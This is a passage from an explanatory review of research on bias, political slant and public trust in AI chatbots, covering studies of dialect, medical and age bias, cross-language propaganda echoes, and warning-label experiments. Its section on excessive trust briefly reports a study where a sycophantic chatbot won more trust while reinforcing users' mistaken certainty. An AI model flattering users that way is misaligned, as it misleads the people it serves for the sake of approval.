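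Real people don't always follow a chatbot's advice, which reduces both numbers, and most questions are not about emergencies. For everyday purposes such as understanding a test result, a mistake usually does less harm and the convenience matters more. DeVerna and colleagues count plain explanations at any hour among the benefits of chatbots, but worry that offering chatbots to poorly served communities could weaken the incentive to provide doctors and nurses there. Good advice is also less useful to people who can't act on it. For example, someone who asked a chatbot because they couldn't afford a doctor may be unable to afford the hospital it recommends.

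## Bias and discrimination

An average error rate doesn't show which groups the errors affect. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time in English may be right far less often in Somali, and one that describes most groups fairly may still demean a few. Surveys of AI risk often call both problems "bias" and list them under misinformation, although only some cases involve a false statement.

Suppose a recruiter uses a chatbot to choose between job applicants, one of whom is 58. The chatbot could claim that people over 55 can't learn new software, which is a false generalisation. Its summary of the applicant's CV could mention a gap in employment but omit a recent qualification, which would make the summary unfair even if every sentence in it were true. If the applicant asks it in Tagalog about pension rules, it could give outdated information, even if it answers the same question correctly in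 English. Or it could recommend interviewing a 35-year-old with the same qualifications instead of the 58-year-old.

Researchers distinguish *representational harm*, which comes from portraying a group falsely or demeaningly, from *allocative harm*, in which a group receives worse decisions, services or opportunities. One can lead to the other, since a recruiter who reads that older people can't learn may stop interviewing them. A fact-check would detect only part of this:

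| Kind of bias | Main harm | What a fact-check would find |
|---|---|---|
| False generalisation about a group | Representational | The error, if the claim is specific enough to test |
| Slanted selection of true facts | Representational | No false sentence |
| Less accurate answers for some users | Allocative | The errors, but only if somebody checks each language or group |
| Unequal decisions | Allocative | Nothing, because a recommendation is neither true nor false |

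A narrow definition of misinformation covers the outdated pension rules and the remark about older people, and a broad one also covers the slanted summary. Neither covers the recommendation, which may harm the applicant most.

### Changing one detail

Some bias does not show in any single answer, so researchers usually look for it by comparing answers. They write a prompt, make a copy that differs in one attribute, such as an applicant's age, and send both to the model. If they do this often enough, a consistent difference in the output must come from that attribute.

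Suppose a model reads two versions of each of 500 CVs, one giving the applicant's age as 35 and the other as 58, and decides whether to recommend an interview. It recommends one for 300 of the versions that give the age as 35 (60%) and 260 of those that give it as 58 (52%), a difference of 8 percentage points.

Models can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so researchers also have to rule out chance. Suppose 250 CVs earned an interview at both ages, 50 only at age 35 and 10 only at age 58. If age made no difference, the 60 CVs with mixed results should split about evenly. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 50 to 10 less than one time in a million.

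The method misses many problems. If the chatbot gave both applicants the same false information about pensions, the test would show no bias. A model that preferred older applicants for management and younger ones for sales could have a rate difference of zero. Real applicants also seldom differ in only one respect. A 58-year-old's CV contains earlier dates and older software, and a model may react to these even if the age is missing. Different treatment is also sometimes correct. For example, good advice about chest pain depends on the patient's age, so researchers need to know the right answer for each patient, not just whether the answers match.

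### Stereotypes and medical advice

People rarely state their race in a prompt, but their writing can suggest it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested whether language models judge people by their dialect in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in Nature in 2024. They gave models up to GPT-4 texts in African American English and in standard American English, then asked about the writers. The models associated African American English with traits more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans ever recorded in experiments. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, more often convicted them and sentenced them to death.

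When the prompts named African Americans openly, the associations were much more positive, so an auditor who read only what the models wrote about the group would have missed the hidden stereotypes. Training on human feedback widened the gap between the open and hidden stereotypes, probably because the people giving feedback notice offensive statements more easily than unequal decisions. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result can't show whether current models still have the hidden stereotypes.

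Age and gender bias can also combine. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, a 2025 Nature paper, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT write and rate CVs. It portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men, and gave older men the highest ratings. Because the people in the CVs are fictional, no individual CV contains a factual error.

Medicine has a clearer standard for identifying bias, because doctors can judge what a patient needs. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (Nature Medicine, 2025), tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case had 32 versions, one without any social label and 31 that described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or wealthy. Across more than 1.7 million answers, the models recommended advanced scans more often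 for patients with a high income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those with low or middle incomes. They recommended a mental health assessment for some groups of gay, bisexual and transgender patients six to seven times as often as doctors thought appropriate.

It is not always clear which patients were worse off. The models also sent homeless patients to urgent care more often, which could save a life or waste the patient's time. But an unnecessary psychiatric assessment is a burden and can be insulting. Because the clinical details were identical, the label alone changed the advice. The study is most relevant to hospitals that give patient records to an LLM. Someone asking about a headache at home may never mention their income, though other details may reveal it.

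### The same question in another language

Researchers can also vary the language of a prompt. For *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) put ten false pro-China claims to 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin. When asked neutral and leading questions, the types that NewsGuard treats as typical of users, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. For example, Mistral's chatbot said in English that it found no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but in Mandarin it said the petition was real and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency.

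Each percentage is based on 220 answers, so the gap amounts to about 20 answers, all about the same ten claims. Differences between individual chatbots are even weaker evidence. Meta's chatbot had the largest relative increase between languages, from 10% to 25%, but that is the difference between two and five answers out of 20. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English.

The subject of the claims mattered more than the language. The chatbots repeated false claims about Taiwan 35% of the time and false claims about the West 20% of the time. Lin and Blachez suspect a data void, because few international outlets cover Taiwanese local news. That would explain why the chatbots repeated false claims about Taiwan 33% of the time even in English, compared with 38% in Mandarin. For claims about the West, where English coverage is plentiful, the gap between languages was twice as large,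 at 15% in English and 25% in Mandarin.

Lin and Blachez also counted stock phrases of Chinese officials, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China". These phrases appeared in 7% of the English answers and 18% of the Mandarin ones. Lin and Blachez were right to count them separately, because they assert political positions that a fact-checker could not simply mark false.

A chatbot can pick up a government's phrasing from search results or from its training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the influence of training data in six studies. They began with two collections of Chinese news articles, one that newspapers had printed from government scripts and one from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset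 for training LLMs. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the wording had spread elsewhere before it reached the dataset.

Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Lin and Blachez report this as "almost one-fourth" of the content on those subjects, but that figure is the top of the range.

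The researchers then tested whether such text could change a model by further training Llama 2, a small open model, on government-scripted articles. After training on 6,400 articles, almost 80% of the time its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of the original model, where 50% would mean no change. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, and ordinary Chinese web text had the weakest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on the most scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

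Commercial models show the pattern one would expect if they had learned from similar text. GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in Chinese and English, and nine assistants compared the answers without knowing which language each came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time on questions unrelated to China. The 75.3% figure doesn't measure how large the differences were, so either slight differences in tone or outright propaganda could produce it.

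Finally, the researchers compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about its government were in the local language relative to English. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the rest in many other ways. Waight and colleagues concede that each study's results could have other explanations. The training experiment makes their own explanation more plausible because it shows that the mechanism can work, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles the training of a commercial model.

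The models in the paper are old, so Messing, one of its authors, repeated the main tests on current ones in 2026. Lower press freedom went with more favourable answers, with a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro favoured China in both languages, so comparing its English and Chinese answers would understate its slant.

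A user who reads only one language cannot notice any of this. ISD's study of election questions found lower accuracy in Spanish than in English, so the problem also exists outside countries with state-controlled media. LLMs can reduce the gap too, because they can draw on sources the user cannot read. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that only Turkish sources had debunked some conspiracy theories, and that a chatbot had found these sources and summarised them for him in English.

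### Accurate text with a political slant

Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, use the term "communication bias" for output that systematically favours certain social, cultural or political perspectives. Such output can consist of falsehoods, selected facts, or claims that are neither true nor false. Kuenzler and Schmid argue that the European Union's rules on AI and online platforms address this bias mostly as a by-product of measures against illegal or unsafe content.

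*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), published in PNAS Nexus, tested whether slanted but accurate text affects readers' opinions. In the experiment, 1,912 Americans read summaries, from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o, about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests for ethnic studies in 1968. The researchers had either told GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher or steered it towards a liberal or conservative view. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then rated their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

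| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

The default summary therefore moved opinions by 0.1 points compared with Wikipedia, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step to the left. The effect was statistically significant overall but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. The evidence that someone can deliberately slant a history summary is stronger than the evidence that GPT-4o did so by default.

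The researchers also chose events that few people know about. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that they would probably have found no effect with the attacks of 11 September 2001, because most people already hold firm views about them. The experiment compares GPT-4o with Wikipedia, whose articles also reflect their authors' choices of emphasis, so a difference between the two texts doesn't show which is closer to neutral.

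The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, nevertheless recorded the study as harm in its incident monitor. *AI Chatbot Biases Influence Public Political Opinions* (2026) includes an AI-written explanation that classes influence on political opinions as an indirect harm to communities. By that standard, every persuasive history book would also count as an incident. Anyone who uses such a database to count harms should check whether an entry describes an injury or, as here, a 0.1-point difference in an experiment.

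### Tests of even-handedness

Developers now publish tests of political slant, and they define it in different ways. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model graded ChatGPT's answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
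- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as its own
- covering one side more than another
- declining to answer without good reason.

On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means less bias, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models of 2025 scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

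OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That total includes answers on unrelated subjects, such as recipes and computer code. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, nearly 1% of the political answers could be biased and the estimate would still be correct. The test also left out web search, so it can't detect bias in ChatGPT's choice of sources.

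Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' approach to healthcare and another for an essay defending the Republicans'. A Claude model graded whether both answers were equally thorough and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. According to Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, the later Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%.

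A model can do well on this measure even if it gives one-sided answers, as long as it does so equally for both sides. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model in the test. Whether a one-sided answer is a fault depends on the request, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay usually doesn't want a balanced one.

Anthropic's evaluation of political bias put two competitors slightly ahead of its own models, though a company grading its own products naturally invites suspicion. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude's grades on even-handedness 92% of the time, but this may reflect a bias the two models share. They disagreed most about Llama 4, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that had not done what the user asked.

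### When the instructions create the slant

Journalists got much less favourable results in a Washington Post test from June, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). They asked models political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, for instance endorsing higher taxes on the wealthy and a single public health insurer. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok and Arya, a model that the social network Gab advertises as conservative, also gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude.

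Someone then did replicate the test and changed its conditions one at a time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports how often the answers contained only left-leaning arguments:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without questions about fringe positions | 16% | 0% |

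The Post asked for answers of 30 words, which left little room for a second opinion. It also told the models not to give "the essay" a title. Further tests suggested that the word "essay" may have led the models to argue for one side, though the differences were within the margin of error. The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Few Republicans would say yes, so a model's answer of no is hardly evidence of left-wing bias.

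Some slant remained. Under the most lenient conditions in the table, GPT-5.5 usually mentioned both sides, but a stricter grading put 67% of its answers at least somewhat left of centre, most of them moderately so, compared with about 16% for Claude Opus 4.8. The Post's method measured only whether a model mentioned both sides, not whether it gave them equal weight.

Rankings are just as sensitive to the method. The company Vetto tested neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, with another model playing the user. Grok 4.3 came first, with a pass rate of 72%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in the Post's test of short answers, came last, with 30%, perhaps because it gave way to a persistent user. Because models tend to move towards the user's own views, any test with a single question is incomplete.

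The country matters as well. Before Sweden's election in 2026, researchers had six models write just over 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues and compared them with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party. OpenAI's GPT mostly wrote neutral texts. Only Grok differed from the others, on migration, crime and gender. The tasks were not the same as the Post's, but part of the contrast may come from where each country's political middle is, since a view on public healthcare that counts as left-wing in Washington can be ordinary in Stockholm.

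### What neutrality requires

Much of the dispute over political slant is about what a neutral answer would be. One view is that a chatbot should present both sides fairly and leave the choice to the user. OpenAI and Anthropic aim for something like this, and people seem to like it. Andrew Hall of Stanford, who had worked on an earlier survey of 10,000 Americans, told Schaul that respondents preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's position.

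Presenting both sides works badly when one side is wrong, as with the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Tariffs are a similar example in the rerun of the Post's test. Evidence that they tend to be harmful now sounds left-leaning in the United States, although most Republicans used to cite it. On this second view, a chatbot should follow the evidence even if that favours one party.

Hall suggests separating questions of fact from questions of value. The speed of light can be measured, but most political questions depend on people's values as well as the facts. For example, economists can estimate how a tariff affects prices, but not how much a factory town's jobs are worth to the country. A chatbot could be firm about the estimate and balanced about the trade-off. This is harder in practice, because a writer influences the conclusion by choosing which estimates to include.

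A third possible standard is public opinion. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, found a "concerning misalignment of values between ChatGPT and the average American". Schaul notes that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have long supported. But a chatbot that followed majority opinion would have to give different answers in different countries, and would have defended slavery in some places and periods.

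Some scholars think neutrality is impossible, because a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit whoever is already stronger. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told Schaul that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about" and worries more about harm to vulnerable people. The objection is a strong one, since Gemini gave both sides even on whether to conquer territory for resources, and the people living there might not consider that neutral. Still, some slants are less acceptable than others, and a company that can't be perfectly neutral can at least avoid writing three paragraphs for one party and a single sentence for the other.

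The question has legal consequences because the Trump administration has ordered that AI models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and whoever enforces that order has to choose one of these standards. The administration also told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance. So far the pressure seems to have had little effect on the models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed much as Washington's politics shifted.

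### Reflecting bias and amplifying it

Surveys of AI risk often claim that models amplify bias and don't merely reflect it, meaning that their output is more skewed than the text they learned from. This can easily result from how the software picks words. Suppose that 60% of the surgeons in the training text are men and that the model learns this exactly. About 60% of the surgeons in its stories will be men if the software picks each word in proportion to its probability, but all of them will be men if it always picks the most probable word.

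Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually compare models' output with the real world. According to the US census, women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age, but Guilbeault and colleagues found that nine language models associated women with younger ages across occupations. They found the same pattern in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google and YouTube, which suggests that the models learned at least part of the distortion from the internet. Comparing the models with the workforce shows that their output is distorted, but it doesn't show that they are more biased than their sources.

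The word "amplify" describes political slant even less accurately. Most Americans support the death penalty, but several models give answers that oppose it. Fine-tuning can evidently push a model away from common views as well as towards them.

People can also adopt a system's bias and carry it further. Glickman and Sharot tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2024). Participants judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy, and chose sad 53% of the time. An algorithm that learned from their answers chose sad 65% of the time. New participants who saw the algorithm's judgements then became more likely to choose sad, and shifted more than people who saw other humans' judgements. The algorithm was an image classifier, not an LLM, but the experiment shows a bias growing first in the algorithm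 and then in its users. It also found that an accurate algorithm made people's judgements more accurate, so the same influence can reduce a bias.

Whether a language model makes hiring more discriminatory depends on how recruiters would choose without it. If recruiters without a model invited younger applicants 12 percentage points more often than equally qualified older ones, a model with a gap of 8 points might reduce discrimination overall, even though it is biased. But it might increase discrimination if recruiters trusted its ranking and stopped reading the CVs of older applicants they would otherwise have noticed. A prompt-pair test of the model can't distinguish between these outcomes, so researchers would have to randomly assign recruiters to work with or without it and compare whom they invite.

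## Trust in models and in other sources

Researchers use *trust* for an attitude and *reliance* for a behaviour, and one can exist without the other. A recruiter who stops reading CVs because a chatbot has already ranked them is relying on the chatbot, whatever attitude they report in a survey. A doctor may distrust a chatbot but use it anyway because many patients are waiting. *Trustworthiness* is how far the system deserves trust.

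Trust also depends on what people expect a model to do. Someone may trust a model's competence, and expect correct answers about medicine, but not trust its safety, perhaps because they fear it will leak their test results or encourage a person in crisis to hurt themselves. A chatbot's mistake about a pharmacy's opening hours is evidence about its competence but not much evidence about its safety. Trust in newspapers, doctors and public institutions is separate from both. Chua and colleagues argue that false output lowers trust in experts and public figures as well as in AI, but evidence about chatbots alone can't establish this wider effect.

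### When less trust leads to better decisions

Researchers can measure reliance more precisely than trust. They can express over-reliance as the probability that a person accepts a wrong answer, and under-reliance as the probability that a person rejects a right one. Calculating either requires knowing which answers were right, and polls don't provide that information.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot 100 questions about vaccines and accepts every answer, so over-reliance is 100% and under-reliance is zero. After reading about chatbots' mistakes, the parent rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. They look elsewhere each time they reject an answer, and half of these searches lead them to the right one.

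On a difficult subject, such as the rules for catch-up doses in a small country, the chatbot might get only 60 questions right. The trusting parent then ends up with 60 correct answers. The sceptical parent accepts 48 correct answers, rejects the other 12 along with 24 wrong ones, and finds the right answer to 18 of those 36 questions elsewhere. That makes 66, six more than the trusting parent. If the questions are basic and the chatbot gets 90 right, the sceptical parent accepts 72 correct answers, rejects 18 correct and six wrong ones, and finds the right answer to 12 of those 24 questions elsewhere. That makes 84, six fewer than the trusting parent.

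More generally, let a be the model's accuracy, O over-reliance, U under-reliance and b the accuracy of whatever the person consults instead. Someone who used to accept everything benefits from scepticism only if

(1 − a) × (1 − O) × b > a × U × (1 − b)

The left side is the share of questions on which people reject a wrong answer and then find the right one, and the right side is the share on which they reject a right answer and fail to find it again. Lost trust therefore does more damage when models are accurate and the alternatives are poor, and the level of suspicion that suited the chatbots of 2023 could be too high for more accurate ones.

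### What surveys of trust show

Few people trust chatbots for news, but those who use them trust them much more. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of an annual survey in dozens of countries, 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. In the UK, where only 4% of people get news from chatbots each week, Press Gazette reports that 6% trust their answers.

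The survey found that the people who see the most chatbot answers trust chatbots the most, which one might not expect if errors steadily destroyed trust. Good experiences may increase trust, but people who trusted chatbots from the beginning may also have been more likely to try them, and people who lost trust may have stopped using them and joined the non-users. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

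In the same survey, only 4% of respondents in 27 countries said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all, so somewhat under half of these users said they click through regularly. They were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked through to verify the news. People may exaggerate how often they check, though, and those who click on a link may not notice that the source contradicts the chatbot's answer.

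The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, an earlier survey in six countries, found that weekly use of generative AI had risen from 18% to 34% in a year. This doesn't prove that trust was growing too, since use can grow because the tools are convenient. The news surveys also don't show whether people think chatbots are safe. KFF found that many people consulted a doctor after asking AI about their health. That is closer to a measure of reliance, but it doesn't show whether those who didn't consult a doctor had received good answers.

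### Whether people notice errors and trust the model less

An error can reduce a person's trust only if they notice it or somebody tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many inaccurate claims a persuader made and whether people suspected it of making things up. People seem to notice errors more often when they know the subject or see an obvious contradiction. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries about ChatGPT between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used LLMs, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Those who said they had not may have encountered none, or may have believed the ones they saw.

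When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of survey respondents reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. Some seem to have lost trust during the survey itself, because it showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that the example made every answer AI had ever given them feel insecure. Many others described the fairly sensible approach of basing their trust on the stakes, such as believing ChatGPT about everyday purchases but never about an important subject they didn't know. The findings are limited because the researchers recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and emails, and because people are not always good at explaining why their attitudes changed.

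Reactions also depend on the kind of error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, sorted people's comments on different mistakes. After a hallucination, 17.5% of comments expressed distrust and 20.1% said that future trust would depend on the chatbot's performance. After a biased answer, 40% of comments called the error minor. Users could therefore lose little trust in a chatbot whose answers keep demeaning or disadvantaging a group, especially if they don't belong to that group.

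People can also lose trust for poor reasons. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people treat an AI's failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence that it is bad at everything. This is a mistake, since a model that miscounts the letters in a word may still explain a blood test well. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, unhelpful answers reduced trust significantly more when they did not resemble what a person might have said, although both kinds were equally uninformative. A plausible error about a vaccine may therefore reduce trust less than a silly one, even if it is more harmful to health.

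Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how quickly people revise their expectations of an AI's accuracy. They had 240 participants check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed between tasks. In each of 7,200 trials, participants either accepted the AI's output or acted on their own. They revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies. For example, if a run of errors should have lowered someone's estimate from 80% to 60%, they would typically have lowered it to about 70%.

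This seems to conflict with research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake abandoned it more readily than they abandoned a human adviser. The difference in design may explain the conflict. Biswas and colleagues showed people a sequence of successes and failures, and a dramatic failure may matter more when people know nothing else about the algorithm. Norms may also matter. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* argues that people judge an algorithm's errors less severely where algorithms are the usual way of doing things. *As the status quo shifts we're becoming more forgiving* (The Week, 2025) describes participants who became harsher on humans than on algorithms for the same mistakes. If this is right, people will forgive chatbots more easily as chatbots become ordinary, whether or not this is warranted.

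How a chatbot handles its mistake can also affect trust. In an experiment in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people made small talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which then told them something false, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. They later received a correction from Drew, an "expert" chatbot or a web page. All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement about equally well. People corrected by Drew rated its trustworthiness 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 and 4.76 in the other two groups.

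Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. Their experiment can't show this, because every group saw an error and nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness beforehand. It does show that a chatbot that admits a mistake fares better than one whose mistake others expose. This could benefit users if it rewards honesty, but it could also let a chatbot keep people's trust while making just as many errors.

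### Whether lost trust spreads to other models and publishers

An error by one chatbot can make people suspicious of others. For *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies in which 3,724 participants read about failures in government services, such as an error in calculating someone's disability benefits. Participants generalised an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalised a person's failure to other people. They seem to have thought of algorithms as all much the same.

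Longoni and colleagues point out that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another, because different agencies and contractors build them. Chatbots, however, learn from overlapping text and retrieve many of the same web pages, so a false answer from one is some evidence that another would make the same mistake. A person who trusts all chatbots a little less after one gives a false answer may be reasoning well, but audits have found large differences between chatbots, which is a good reason not to treat them as identical.

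Trust can also spread between tasks. Biswas and colleagues found that if a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three or four points higher. Good grammar corrections could therefore make someone too confident about a chatbot's medical advice. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that people generalise more from one AI's wrongdoing to all AIs than from one person's wrongdoing to all people. That study concerned moral behaviour, so it is more relevant to trust in models' safety than in their accuracy.

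When a person uses an AI and something goes wrong, the person may get most of the blame. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants evaluated experts who had AI support. When the expert failed, participants trusted the expert less, but their trust in the AI did not measurably change. The researchers didn't test whether these two effects differed significantly from each other. Still, the result suggests that when doctors or journalists pass on a chatbot's mistake, people could lose trust in them but not in the chatbot.

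Publishers also worry that a chatbot will misquote them and readers will think the mistake was theirs. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31% of more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. Readers do connect an answer with the outlets it cites, and one person interviewed for the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) called trust "a transitive property". Some of the 20 interviewees, all of whom get news from AI, looked for names such as CNN in the citations and trusted the answer on that basis, often without clicking.

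These findings show that trust in the publisher carries over to the chatbot. A chatbot's error would hurt the publisher only if distrust of the chatbot carried over to the publisher, which neither the EBU audit nor the interviews measured. Readers would also have to discover the error without learning that the chatbot had introduced it. Someone who clicks through to check will usually find that the article was correct and blame the chatbot. The reader most likely to blame the publisher is one who learns from another source that the claim is false and never opens the article.

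### The opposite worry

People may also trust chatbots too much. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. This figure doesn't measure over-reliance, since much of the output was presumably correct and some tasks aren't worth checking. But over half of employees reported mistakes at work from relying on AI too much.

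Flattery can increase trust without improving accuracy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more than the non-sycophantic one, rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. It also made them surer that they were in the right, so it would have been better if they had trusted it less. A developer who measured success by customers' trust would favour the worse chatbot.

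Warnings are an obvious remedy for excessive trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether warnings about health information have any effect beyond making people nervous. The study assigned 500 American adults to one of five groups. One group saw only the standard notice that AI can make mistakes. The other four read a series of cards, each explaining a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and two of these four groups also learned how features of LLMs cause these problems. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations and rated their trust.

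The content of the cards came from two classifications of risk, a general one by Weidinger and colleagues and a public-health one by Zhou, Chen and colleagues. The experiment therefore tested how ordinary people respond to the kind of warning that survey papers contain. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.13 with the standard notice and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how LLMs work had no statistically significant additional effect.

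The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use an LLM. Average confidence was 3.97 with the standard notice and 3.85 with the cards, which is not a significant difference. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. Trust fell on every subscale, which covered competence, honesty, concern for the user's well-being, willingness to share personal details and willingness to follow advice. The warnings therefore seem to have lowered people's opinion of LLMs in general instead of teaching them which answers to doubt.

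The cards seemed to help some participants. With only the standard notice, people who knew least about LLMs trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most in this group, bringing it closer to that of better-informed people. Participants who already understood LLMs became more confident in their decisions after reading the cards. However, the researchers measured knowledge of LLMs with only two questions.

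The warnings made people less inclined to prefer an LLM to a search engine for medical questions and for help with a disability or chronic condition. They had no detectable effect on preferences for emotional companionship, where people preferred LLMs with or without warnings. Flattery may matter most in this use, and a warning about factual errors gives lonely people little reason to stop using an LLM for company.

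The lower trust in this experiment is a benefit only if participants had trusted LLMs too much, and the researchers didn't test whether participants then rejected wrong answers or right ones. Confidence is also an imperfect goal, since a person can be confident and mistaken. A better test would give people both correct and incorrect answers after the warning and measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

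### Distrust of everything

The broadest version of the argument is that false output makes people doubt all sources, including accurate ones. When the EBU published its audit, its representative Jean Philip De Tender said that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all", and that this can discourage them from taking part in democracy.

General distrust can do more harm than the falsehoods that provoked it. Suppose a reader sees 100 headlines, of which 90 are true, and at first believes 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. If alarm about AI lowers both figures by 20 percentage points, the reader believes two fewer false headlines but also 18 fewer true ones, and is no better at telling them apart.

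Labelling text as AI-generated can make people trust it less, even when it is accurate. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which labelling headlines "AI-generated" made people think they were less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. In another study, readers considered articles with such a label less trustworthy, even though they rated them as accurate and fair. Listing an article's sources reduced this loss of trust. In research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, labelling persuasive messages did not make them less persuasive, so people may say they distrust AI text and still be persuaded by it.

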